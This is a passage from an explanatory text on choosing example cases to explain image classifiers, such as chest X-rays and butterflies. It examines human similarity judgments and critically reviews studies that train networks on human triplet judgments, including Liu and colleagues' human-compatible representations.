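Here $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, $A\cap B$ contains the shared features, and $A-B$ contains those that only $a$ has. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can vary with the task. Suppose $f$ simply counts features, and that North Korea and China share 5, North Korea has 3 of its own and China has 8 of its own. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1.5 − 1.6 = 1.9, while that of China to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.6 = 0.4. The similarity is lower when the better-known country comes first, because its many distinctive features then get the larger weight.

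The asymmetry does not appear reliably. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 students to rate pairs of countries and animals from 1 to 9, half of them in one direction and half in the other. When students rated only these pairs, the countries averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other, and the animals averaged 4.88 in both. Aguilar and Medin found asymmetric ratings only in a later experiment that varied the direction within each participant's questions. Asymmetry probably matters little for case-based explanations, since the doctor always compares a new X-ray with stored ones and not the reverse.

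Context matters more, because when a system displays several cases, people see each one in the context of the others. Tversky argued that the items on offer affect which features people use to group them, and so how similar the items seem. The evidence for this particular effect is mixed. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2014 study by Evers and Lakens that found an average effect of 4.75% but also reported "no indication of any remaining effect" (0.41%).

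In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found that participants judged a target to be more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed distance can reproduce this pattern, because A would have to be closer to the target than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A. Any model that uses a fixed distance must therefore get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

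Robert Nosofsky, another psychologist, defended the geometric approach in 1986. As Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues summarise his result in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), distances can fit human judgments very well if the dimensions get different weights in different contexts. One way to write such a distance is

$$d_w(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Suppose two numbers describe each X-ray, one for lung haziness and one for heart size. The new X-ray is (4, 2), and the hospital has two old ones, G at (4, 5) and H at (6, 2). G differs from the new X-ray only in its larger heart, and H only in its hazier lungs.

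| What the doctor is looking for | Weight on haziness | Weight on heart size | Distance to G | Distance to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1 | 1 | 3 | **2** |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 0.25 | **1.5** | 4 |
| An enlarged heart | 0.25 | 4 | 6 | **1** |

The X-rays have not changed, but G is the nearest case for pneumonia and H is the nearest for an enlarged heart. Changing the weights between comparisons can also produce the circular choices that Goldstone and colleagues observed. But a researcher who can choose new weights after seeing each judgment can explain almost any answer. A fair test has to derive the weights from the context and then predict judgments that were not used to fit them.

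### Measurements with images

Born and colleagues ran a test of this kind using human judgments in which each participant saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned these choices into odd-one-out questions, each made up of the two chosen images and one rejected image, with the query as context and the rejected image as the correct answer. They used about a million questions for training and 125,710 for testing.

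Their model uses the query image to compute a matrix $A_c$, which serves the same purpose as Nosofsky's weights but can stretch the representation in any direction. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is $\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_c\tilde{x}_j$, where $\tilde{x}_i$ is an adjusted version of image $i$'s representation. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two show vehicles. When the query is a deer, both people and the model with context pick the canoe.

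Born and colleagues started from three networks, each in its original form and in a version that some of the researchers had tuned to human similarity judgments in earlier work. They compared each version without adjustment, with an adjustment that was the same for every query, and with an adjustment that also used the query.

| Network and its original training | Unadjusted | Fixed adjustment | With context |
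|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, class labels | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| SigLIP, images with text | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2, images alone | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| ViT, tuned to human judgments | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP, tuned to human judgments | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2, tuned to human judgments | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |

Context added about 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed adjustment. The "15% improvement" in the paper's abstract is relative. The gain persisted in the networks that had already learned from human judgments, so a better fixed set of distances does not seem to replace context.

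Before the fixed adjustment, the ViT trained on class labels scored only about 5 points above the 33% expected from guessing. This fits the argument that learning labels doesn't teach a network human similarity, and the adjustment closed only part of the gap. But the three networks may differ in more than their training goal. Born and colleagues also excluded questions in which two images came from the same class, so the result can't show how well the network orders cases within a class. A network would need to do this to find the best pneumonia X-ray to show beside another.

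The test questions also assume that images a person picks as similar to the same query are similar to each other, but participants were never asked whether they were. Someone might pick one image because it matches the query's colour and another because it matches its shape, without finding the two images alike. Born and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one person answered each original question, so the scores include individual quirks as well as shared judgments.

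### Measurements with words

Language models come closer to human judgments, at least for single words. Linhardt and colleagues asked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and took the majority answer from at least 17 people for each of 2,539 such triplets. They then compared these answers with the distances between the words inside 32 models. The best layer of each model agreed with the majority on 59% to 82% of the triplets, while the average person agreed on 82%. The model scores are somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results. One of the top scorers was among the smallest models.

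Similar totals can hide different ideas of similarity. Given "cat" and a choice between "rat" and "meow", most people chose "meow", but every model with only its initial training on text put "rat" closer. The models seem to have grouped the two animals, whereas people linked the cat with its sound. Neither answer is wrong, because the question didn't specify which kind of closeness in meaning to use.

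Linhardt and colleagues also checked whether the models were less decisive where people disagreed. They compared the distances from the reference word to the two candidates, and found only a weak correlation (below 0.4) with how far people agreed. So even if a model usually matches the majority, its distances may do little to show which choices would divide people. Agreement with the majority also depended on how they questioned the model. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, matched the majority on 80% of triplets when they used its internal distances, but on only 48% when they asked it in words.

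*Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) found much lower agreement. In each comparison, participants saw two pairs of words, images or both, and chose the more similar pair. Twelve models that turn text or images into representations agreed with the 115 participants on 52% to 69% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The participants agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. On comparisons that exactly two people had judged, they gave the same answer 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.056.

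Li and colleagues interpret this as real differences in how people see similarity. Their random pairing of words probably contributed to the disagreement, because many comparisons between unrelated pairs have no obvious answer. It would be unfair to count every disagreement between a model and a participant as the model's mistake when a second participant would have disagreed nearly as often.

### Choosing whose judgments to use

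A developer who wants to retrieve cases that people find similar has to decide which people to ask. Someone without medical training might match two chest X-rays by the outline of the body or the brightness of the image, while a radiologist might match them by the position of a shadow in the lung. In Goodman's airport example, the bystander's judgment of similarity is likewise a poor guide to what the pilot needs. The task also matters, because the same radiologist may need case G when checking for pneumonia and case H when checking the heart, but a single fixed representation would return the same nearest neighbour both times.

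The safest approach is therefore to ask the people who will use the system for their judgments, using a question that reflects the decision they have to make. Several people should judge at least some of the same triplets, so that the developer can tell whether the model is poor or the users themselves disagree. Almost anyone can compare butterflies, so those judgments are easy to collect, but radiologists' time is expensive. If the developer asks laypeople about X-rays instead, the system may learn to retrieve cases that look similar to laypeople but not to radiologists.

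## Training a model on human judgments of similarity

A developer who has collected similarity triplets can ignore them and have the system retrieve the classifier's own nearest neighbours, or can train a second network on the triplets alone and let it choose the cases. With a second network, the classifier affects the choice only under justification, where its answer decides which class the system searches.

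Medical search tools already use their own networks to retrieve cases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes SMILY, a tool for pathologists. A pathologist submits an image, a pre-trained network turns it into 128 numbers, and SMILY displays the closest images from past cases with their diagnoses. The pathologist can refine the results with sliders for particular concepts, then compares the images and decides. Liu and colleagues' objection that a separate network serves to persuade doesn't apply here, as long as the screen doesn't show a classifier's answer that the cases could be used to justify.

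The remaining option is to train one network on labels and triplets together, so that the same representation is used for both prediction and search. In 2018, *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)*, by Codella, Lin and colleagues, trained one representation on both diagnoses and human similarity judgments for images of skin lesions. Liu and colleagues proposed training on labels and triplets in 2023 and called the result a human-compatible representation. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work on how representations affect the choice of neighbours as explanations, although CHAI had already addressed this. Their study added an ordinary classification layer, individual triplet judgments and experiments in which people used the cases.

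### The combined loss

Liu and colleagues start from ResNet-18, an image network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. They add a layer that turns its output into a representation of either 50 or 512 numbers. A classification layer then turns the representation into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the whole network to minimize the following loss.

$$\lambda\Big[-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p(y\mid x)\Big]+(1-\lambda)\Big[\sum_{(r,\,x^{+},\,x^{-})}\max\big(d(r,x^{+})-d(r,x^{-})+1,\;0\big)\Big]$$

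The first bracket is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier. Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true label $y$ of example $x$. The loss is 0.105 when this probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1, so it is largest when the network is confidently wrong.

The second bracket adds up a penalty for each triplet. The symbols are the same as for triplet accuracy, with $x^{+}$ for the candidate the person chose. The penalty is zero only if $x^{-}$ is farther from the reference than $x^{+}$ is by at least 1. This required gap, called the margin, prevents the network from satisfying every triplet by giving all images the same representation, which would make every distance 0.

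The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the labels and the triplets. At $\lambda=1$ the triplets have no effect and the result is an ordinary classifier. At $\lambda=0$ the labels have no effect, so the network learns similarity but can't classify anything. Liu and colleagues use 0.5 for their main results.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the network gives the true label of one X-ray a probability of 0.9, and in one triplet the chosen candidate is at distance 2.0 from the reference and the other candidate is at distance 2.4.

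$$0.5\times 0.105+0.5\times\max(2.0-2.4+1,\;0)=0.053+0.300\approx 0.35$$

The network already ranks the two candidates in the same order as the person did, but their distances differ by only 0.4, so most of the loss comes from the triplet. Further training moves the distances to 1.5 and 2.8.

$$0.5\times 0.105+0.5\times\max(1.5-2.8+1,\;0)=0.053+0\approx 0.05$$

The gap is now 1.3, so the triplet adds nothing to the loss and stops affecting training unless later changes push the gap below 1 again. The remaining loss comes from classification and never quite reaches zero.

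The judgments were cheap to collect. Liu and colleagues paid online workers with no medical training about $76 in total for 4,000 triplets of butterflies and moths, and $80 for 2,000 triplets of chest X-rays.

### A test with simulated insects

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person before testing it on real people. The simulation let them control how closely the person's similarity judgments matched the labels. They generated 2,000 images of two fictional insect species that vary in head size, body size, tail length and texture. Only head size and body size determine the species. Insects with both a mid-sized head and a mid-sized body belong to one species, and all the rest belong to the other.

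The simulated person compared insects by a weighted distance, like the doctor who gave different weights to lung haziness and heart size. Its answers to 40,000 triplet questions for each set of weights served as training data. In the test of neutral decision support, it gave the label of whichever displayed insect was closer to the new one by its own weighted distance.

Liu and colleagues measured how well a person's idea of similarity matches the labels by calculating how often the person would classify an insect correctly by copying the label of the insect they judge most similar. A person who considers only tail length and texture scores 50%, no better than guessing. One who weights all four features equally scores 100%. To get a score of 92%, the researchers gave one of the informative features a weight of 1 and the other three features a weight of 256.

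With neutral decision support, the simulated person answered correctly 89.7% of the time when the cases came from the classification-trained representation, 86.8% when they came from a representation trained on similarity alone, and 94.9% when they came from the human-compatible one. The simulated person also found the human-compatible neighbours more similar to the new insect than the classification-trained ones. Given one of each, it preferred the human-compatible neighbour 88.0% of the time when both came from the predicted species and 95.8% of the time when both came from the other species.

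The similarity-only representation did worst, even though it was built to match the person. A system that copied the person's similarity judgments perfectly would show the insect from each species that the person finds most similar to the new one, and the person would pick the closer of the two. They would have picked the same insect from the whole collection, so they would be right exactly as often as when searching alone, here 92% of the time. A perfect copy would save the person the search but add no knowledge of which features matter.

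### Triplets that contradict the labels

The human-compatible representation in these results was trained on only some of the person's judgments. Suppose the reference is an X-ray of a large patient with pneumonia. One candidate shows a small patient with pneumonia, and the other shows a large patient with healthy lungs. A layperson may well choose the healthy X-ray as more similar because the outlines match. The triplet loss then pulls the reference towards the healthy X-ray, while the cross-entropy loss pushes the two apart.

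Liu and colleagues call a triplet classification-inconsistent if the person chose a candidate from another class over one from the reference's own class, and their filter removes these triplets. The next table compares neutral decision support with and without the filter, for simulated people whose similarity judgments match the labels to different degrees.

| Match between the person's similarity and the labels | Classification-trained | Similarity only | Joint training, filtered | Joint training, unfiltered |
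|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 77.5% | 90.1% | 80.1% |
| 83% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 92.8% | 84.8% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| 92.5% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the filter, joint training did worse than training on labels alone in every row but the last. At 92% the deficit is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the classification-trained figure extends 4.5 points either way. At 80% the deficit is almost ten points and the intervals are far from overlapping. A model that learns everything about how a person judges similarity can therefore select cases that are less useful to that person.

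The filtered version's advantage is less certain. It is under one point at 50% and 80%, and at 92% the two confidence intervals overlap. The gain is clearest in the last row, but there the person's similarity judgments already fit the task, and a similarity-only representation does just as well.

Filtering also changes which examples the person sees. Suppose that, by the person's own distance, the most similar insect of the right species is 1.0 away from the new one, and that the wrong species includes a lookalike at 0.8 and a less similar insect at 1.5. A representation that perfectly copied the person's similarity judgments would show the lookalike, and the person would answer wrongly. If the human-compatible representation places the less similar insect nearer, the person sees that one and answers correctly, because the system left out the most confusing case. The head-to-head comparisons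 at 92% are consistent with this. In choices between neighbours from the other species, the simulated person preferred the human-compatible one 99.1% of the time without the filter and 95.8% with it. But a doctor might want to know that some healthy chest looks more like the new X-ray than any case of pneumonia does, because she would then know not to rely on appearance.

With judgments from real people, the filter removed 15.75% of the butterfly triplets and 20.69% of the X-ray triplets. A triplet can contradict the labels only if it offers one candidate from each class. Half the X-rays show pneumonia, so if the candidates are drawn at random, only about half the triplets do. In those triplets, people must have chosen the X-ray with the wrong diagnosis about 41% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so what looked similar to these laypeople had little to do with pneumonia.

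Liu and colleagues also simulated neutral decision support on the real images, using the similarity-only network that best predicted the human triplet judgments in place of a person.

| Images and size of representation | Classification-trained | Joint training, unfiltered | Joint training, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and moths, 50 numbers | 67.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Butterflies and moths, 512 numbers | 87.5% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
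| X-rays, 50 numbers | 71.1% | 74.2% | 73.2% |
| X-rays, 512 numbers | 72.6% | 77.9% | 80.4% |

The paper describes filtering as beneficial here too, but it helped only with the larger representation. With the 50-number representation, the unfiltered version did slightly better on both tasks. The butterfly test set has just 40 images, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. These results are not enough to conclude that the filter is always worth using.

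The filter also lowers triplet accuracy. On the butterfly images, joint training with 50 numbers matched human judgments on 76.2% of triplets without the filter and 70.7% with it, compared with 61.0% for the classification-trained representation. An existing measure of visual similarity that had not been trained on these triplets matched only about 55%, so asking people about the task's own images was worthwhile. On the X-rays, with 512 numbers, triplet accuracy was 58.8% after training on labels alone, 60.2% after unfiltered joint training and 56.1% after filtered joint training. (The appendix gives 72.2% for the best joint model in its text but 60.2% in its table.) If the table is right, filtered joint training on X-rays matched human judgments slightly less often than training on labels alone, which makes it harder to attribute any benefit on X-rays to a better match with human similarity.

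### Where the simulated gain came from

A sceptic could object that the filtered triplets only repeat information already in the labels. Every remaining triplet agrees with the labels, so the network may benefit from extra training on which examples belong together without learning anything about how people perceive the examples.

Liu and colleagues checked this by producing 40,000 triplets from the labels alone, treating the candidate from the reference's class as the "more similar" one. With the 92% person, neutral support fell to 72.3%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary classification training. They suggest that the label-derived triplets may have caused overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it performs worse on new examples.

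They then used only the opposite kind of triplet, in which both candidates came from the same class. The network can't learn which label is right from these, because both candidates have the same one. Neutral support reached 96.0%, about the same as the 94.9% with filtered triplets. So in the simulation, the gain came from the person's sense of similarity. The result also suggests that data could be collected more simply by always choosing both candidates from the same class. No answer could then contradict the labels, so there would be nothing to filter.

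The simulation made the method's task easier in other ways. The simulated person never contradicted itself, and it both supplied the training triplets and took the test. Real people disagree with one another, and a hospital would train the model on one group's judgments and show the cases to another. As Liu and colleagues reduced the number of triplets from 40,000, the accuracy of neutral support fell towards that of classification training.

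The choice of $\lambda$ mattered surprisingly little. One would expect a higher value to improve classification at the expense of similarity.

| Training | Classification accuracy | Triplet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.8% | 67.3% |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.8$ | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.5$ | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.2$ | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| Triplets only | none | 97.3% |

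Neutral support for the 92% person rose from 93.5% to 94.9% to 96.0% as $\lambda$ increased from 0.2 to 0.8, but Liu and colleagues found no clear trend across the simulated people. This is probably because the network had enough capacity to do both tasks almost perfectly, and changing the weights on two losses makes little difference when both can be brought close to zero. The weighting should matter more when the tasks conflict, as they do when triplets contradict the labels.

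### Related designs before and since

Codella and colleagues encountered the same conflict between similarity and diagnosis in 2018. They trained a network to place similar images of skin lesions close together, then predicted melanoma from the average vote of the nearest training images. To get human judgments of similarity, they asked a non-expert to group images that looked alike. In one version, the annotator grouped 1,700 images without knowing the diagnoses, so a group could include different diseases. In another, the annotator grouped the images separately within each diagnosis.

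They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen melanoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. They also counted how many of the retrieved images the annotator considered a match for the query. The results with 20 neighbours were as follows.

| Training | AUC | Matching images out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | 0.775 | 4.9 |
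| Diagnoses, and groups that could mix diseases | 0.752 | 6.1 |
| Diagnoses, and groups within each disease | 0.783 | 7.0 |

Both versions retrieved images that looked more alike, but training on the groups that could mix diseases made the predictions worse. This agrees with the effect of filtering in the insect simulation, which used a different network, task and kind of human judgment. The gain from 0.775 to 0.783 is too small to mean much, and with only 3 neighbours the version trained on diagnoses alone was slightly ahead. The count of matching images is also biased towards the last version, because Codella and colleagues scored every system against the same within-disease groups they used to train that version. They did not test whether the cases helped anyone.

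Later work has mostly tried to bring human similarity judgments into large general-purpose image networks. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) left the network unchanged and learned a transformation of its representation, which is a list of numbers. The transformation multiplies the list by a matrix and adds a constant to each number in the result. They fitted it to the millions of odd-one-out answers in the THINGS collection. Their best method minimizes a combination of two losses, plus a penalty on large changes.

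$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{human}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{local}}$$

The first loss, $L_{\text{human}}$, is high when the transformed representation disagrees with people's answers. The second, $L_{\text{local}}$, is high when images that were close together in the original representation no longer are. Like the labels in the method of Liu and colleagues, it keeps the human judgments from overwriting what the network had already learned. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. For one version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, leaving out the second loss had a large effect.

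| | Original | Human judgments only | Human judgments and local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out answers | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Accuracy on new tasks, learned from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

Training on human judgments alone lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Adding the local loss avoided this drop and kept almost all of the agreement with people. THINGS questions compare randomly chosen objects, so people's answers mostly reflect broad categories. A network fitted only to those answers can lose the finer distinctions within a category, which a doctor would need when comparing two cases of pneumonia.

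Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured how often an image's nearest neighbour among about 50,000 images stayed the same after the transformation. It stayed the same for 12.2% of images when the transformation was fitted only to human judgments, and for 76.3% when the local loss was included. If a hospital chose cases using either kind of transformation but left its classifier running on the original representation, many of the cases would not be the classifier's own nearest neighbours.

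Training a network on human judgments of one kind of similarity may also do little to align it with human judgments of another kind. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tuned image networks towards human judgments about the meaning of images, then tested them on judgments about small image patches. It found very small effects, which it attributes partly to the difference between the two kinds of similarity. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning on perceptual similarity largely preserved performance on other tasks in specialised areas such as medical imaging. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the tuned network would find better cases for a hospital.

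All of these methods learn one fixed set of distances, unlike the context-dependent model of Born and colleagues.

### How faithful the jointly trained cases are

Liu and colleagues call their neighbours faithful because the system finds them in the model's own representation. This is correct if "faithful" means near, because the list of numbers that the classification layer receives for the displayed case is close to the list it receives for the new example. This is an advantage over using a separate similarity network.

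But the classification layer does not have to use all of those numbers, just as the two-coordinate classifier ignored its second coordinate. Every simulated person in the insect test relied on tail length and texture, so the network had to encode both to match about 97% of the triplets. An insect can therefore be the nearest neighbour because of its tail, even though the tail has nothing to do with the species.

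In the extreme case, the network could keep the two tasks separate, using some of its 512 numbers to describe what matters for the label and the rest to describe how the image looks to people. The table below gives invented distances for two stored X-rays, measured separately in each part and then combined.

| Stored X-ray | Distance in the part used for the label | Distance in the part used for similarity | Total distance |
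|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.2 | 5 | 5.0 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The system would show S because of its visual similarity, even though R is ten times closer in everything that affects the prediction. The two tasks would then share a representation in name only, and the objection to a separate similarity network would apply almost unchanged. Such a division would explain the small effect of $\lambda$, but two tasks that share most of their features would explain it equally well. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the tasks overlap. A developer could check by measuring distance only along the directions that change the classification layer's output and seeing whether the same cases are still nearest.

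The cases are not faithful in the sense of determination, because the classification layer produces the label without using them. The design of Codella and colleagues is more faithful in this sense if the screen shows all the neighbours that voted, because their votes produce the prediction. A developer could combine the two approaches by fitting a nearest-neighbour wrapper, of the kind Su and colleagues studied, to the human-compatible representation.

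Nobody has measured whether the cases are faithful in the sense of influence. Joint training makes influence harder to estimate, because an X-ray can affect the model both through its label and through every triplet that includes it. An estimate that used only the classification loss would miss the effect of the triplets.

It is also untested whether the explanations help people predict the model's answers, including its wrong ones. The simulated person only had to name an insect's species, and the real participants later only had to name an image's class.

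Joint training also makes the explanation faithful by changing the model to suit it, much as the repair for prototype models did. The jointly trained networks were slightly less accurate on the X-rays, classifying between 95.4% and 97.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.3% for the network trained on labels alone. Joint training also lets people's impressions of similarity shape the network that makes the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues warn that judgments based on X-rays from one gender or racial group might make the representation less reliable for other patients. With a separate similarity network, such a bias would affect the choice of cases but not the prediction.

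As with a wrapper, the cases are faithful only to the new model. If a hospital keeps its old classifier, perhaps because regulators have approved it, and uses the jointly trained network only to find cases, it is again choosing cases with a separate model.

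## What the butterfly and X-ray experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested the jointly trained representation by asking people to distinguish butterflies from moths and healthy chest X-rays from those showing pneumonia. People answered correctly far more often with its cases than with cases from a classifier trained on labels alone. But when people compared the two sets of cases directly, they rated those from the jointly trained representation as hardly more similar to the test image. The method was supposed to work by making the cases look more similar, so it is unclear why the decisions improved.

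### How the experiments worked

The butterfly task used 200 photographs of four species, two of butterflies and two of moths. The X-ray task used the 3,166 images described earlier, with bacterial and viral pneumonia combined into one class. Liu and colleagues kept 20% of the images in each task for testing, or 40 photographs and about 630 X-rays.

The 4,000 butterfly triplets came from 80 online crowdworkers, who answered 50 questions each. The 2,000 X-ray triplets came from 100 crowdworkers, who answered only 20 each because a pilot study suggested that comparing X-rays took more mental effort.

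In the main experiment, each participant classified test images, each shown beside two labelled training images, one from each class. Participants did not see a model's prediction. One group saw training images chosen at random. The other four groups saw images chosen for neutral or persuasive decision support, using either the classification-trained or the human-compatible representation. Each butterfly group had 30 people, and each person judged all 40 test images. Liu and colleagues don't state the size of the X-ray groups, but 252 people passed the attention checks, or about 50 per group if the groups were equal.

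Decision accuracy in these experiments is the share of choices in which participants judged that the case from the correct class looked more similar to the image than the case from the wrong class did. *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral thesis that presents the same experiments, reproduces the screens. The instructions told participants to classify each image by deciding which reference image "looks the most similar", and the question on each screen asked only which reference image looked more similar. Participants might have scored differently if they had been free to use everything they knew about moths.

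### Accuracy with each kind of case

| Cases shown | Butterflies and moths | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, classification-trained | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral, human-compatible | **95.3%** | **79.1%** |
| Persuasive, classification-trained | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, human-compatible | **97.8%** | **90.0%** |

The human-compatible representation did better under both policies on both tasks. If the choice of representation had no effect, the chance of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be at most 2 in 100 million in each of the four comparisons.

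In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report improvements of 17.8% on butterflies and 13.2% on X-rays. These are percentage-point gains over random cases (95.3 − 77.5 and 79.1 − 65.9). The gains over classification-trained cases were 34.8 points on butterflies and 15.3 on X-rays.

On X-rays, the classifier's own nearest neighbours were no more useful than random images, since chance could easily explain the 2.1-point difference. On butterflies, they were 17 points worse than random. Neutral decision support can do worse than random images because it shows the closest image from the wrong class. If the participant also finds that image similar, it is more misleading than a random one.

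The score with random butterfly cases is about what simple matching by species would produce. Each class contains two species. If they are equally common, a random case from the correct class shows the test insect's own species half the time. Someone who always recognised a matching species and otherwise guessed would score

$$0.5\times 100\%+0.5\times 50\%=75\%$$

which is close to the 77.5% that people achieved.

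The 60.5% score is harder to interpret. Over 40 questions, each participant saw 80 labelled reference images from only four species. Anyone trying to learn the species could have recognised most of them by the end, even if the system chose the cases badly. The low score suggests that many participants followed the instructions and judged resemblance separately on each screen. Someone really trying to tell butterflies from moths might be misled less often.

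### A weak preference for the new cases

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the cases directly. Participants saw a test image and two training images from its predicted class, one chosen by each representation, and picked the one that looked more similar. On butterflies, 30 people judged the whole test set and chose the human-compatible case 53.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.1% to 56.2%. This is a statistically significant preference, but a very small one. On X-rays, 50 people made 20 comparisons each and chose the human-compatible case 51.6% of the time, which is not significantly different from a coin toss. (The paper gives a margin of 7.25 points either way for the X-ray figure, but its p-value of 0.379 implies a margin about half that size.)

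This comparison was the study's test of justification. If a hospital wanted to display "pneumonia" beside one supporting X-ray, the experiment gives little reason to expect that joint training would find an X-ray that laypeople see as more similar to the patient's. The large gains apply only to displays with a case from each class.

Triplet accuracy shows a clearer difference on butterflies. The human-compatible version that participants saw agreed with 70.7% of the human judgments in the test set, compared with 63.1% for the classification-trained version. On X-rays, the scores given earlier for the larger representations were all between 56% and 60%, with the classification-trained one in the middle. Even the best network trained on triplets alone reached only 61.8%. (The appendix text gives 69.1%, the same kind of discrepancy noted earlier for the joint model.) If a fifth of the 2,000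 X-ray triplets were used for testing, each X-ray figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too large to tell which version matched people best.

On X-rays, accuracy rose by 15 points, but the model did not get measurably better at predicting people's similarity judgments. The X-ray results therefore don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that their method selects examples that look more similar, or their claim that it consistently combines high classification accuracy with high triplet accuracy.

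### The case from the wrong class

A participant who answers by resemblance is right when the test image looks more like the case from the correct class than the case from the wrong class. A system can therefore improve decisions by showing a correct-class case that looks more like the test image, or a wrong-class case that looks less like it. The table below uses invented numbers for how different a participant finds each case from the test image.

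| Representation | Difference of the correct-class case | Difference of the wrong-class case | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification-trained | 2 | 1.5 | wrong |
| Human-compatible | 2 | 4 | right |

Someone comparing the two correct-class cases would have no preference, even though only one of the two displays leads to the right answer. The study could not detect this kind of difference because it had people compare only cases from the predicted class, which is nearly always the correct one.

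The size of the gain suggests that the wrong-class cases mattered. Suppose both representations had shown the same wrong-class cases, and that people's judgments were consistent. Each extra correct answer would then require the new correct-class case to look closer than the old one. On butterflies, this would have to be true for at least 34.8% of the decisions. If people had no preference on the remaining 65.2%, they would choose the new case

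$$34.8\%+\frac{65.2\%}{2}=67.4\%$$

of the time. The measured figure was 53.2%. To bring the total down that far, people would have had to prefer the old case in about 72% of the remaining comparisons, which would be a strange pattern for a method meant to find better matches. On X-rays, the same calculation gives 57.7%. That is above the measured 51.6%, but the wider of the two possible margins doesn't rule it out.

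The persuasive results also show how much the wrong-class case can matter. When the model's prediction is correct, persuasive support uses the same correct-class case as neutral support but replaces the nearest wrong-class case with the farthest. The classifiers were correct about 97% of the time, so the two conditions differed in almost no other way. With the classification-trained representation, accuracy was 19 points higher under persuasive than neutral support on butterflies and 13.2 points higher on X-rays.

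But the wrong-class cases may not explain everything. Even with the farthest ones, people using the classification-trained representation reached only 79.5% on butterflies, well below the 95.3% reached with human-compatible cases under the neutral policy. The images the classifier placed farthest away may not have looked very different to people, or its correct-class cases may sometimes have been very poor. The direct comparison counted how often people preferred each case, but not by how much. If a representation's cases were slightly better for half the images and much worse for the other half, people would prefer them about half the time, but the representation would still cause many wrong decisions.

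The only direct evidence about the wrong-class cases comes from a simulation, and it suggests the opposite. Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues had the similarity-only network compare the two versions of the butterfly representation that people would later use. It judged the human-compatible case more similar to the test image for 70% of the images when the cases came from the predicted class, and for 97.5% (39 of 40) when they came from the other class. Wrong-class cases that look more like the test image should make the decision harder. The simulation accordingly predicted that the two versions would do equally well, at 87.5% each.

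People scored 95.3% and 60.5%, so the simulation was wrong by about 27 points on the classification-trained cases. Its results for the wrong-class cases are therefore weak evidence of how those cases looked to people. The simulated judge had also learned from the same collection of triplets as the human-compatible representation, so the two may have agreed in ways that people did not. The simulation was more accurate on X-rays. Its prediction was about 9 points too high for the larger classification-trained version and within 2 points for either joint version of the same size.

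If people did find the new wrong-class cases less similar, the filter may be one reason, because it can leave out the most confusing lookalikes, as in the insect example. The butterfly participants saw cases selected with the filter. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the X-ray participants did, so this explanation is harder to assess for the X-ray experiment.

A further experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could have people compare the wrong-class cases in the same way as the others, which would be cheap, since the butterfly comparison cost $24. They could also pair the correct-class cases from one representation with the wrong-class cases from the other. If accuracy depended mainly on which representation supplied the wrong-class cases, the benefit would have little to do with finding a better match for the test image.

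### Other differences between the two representations

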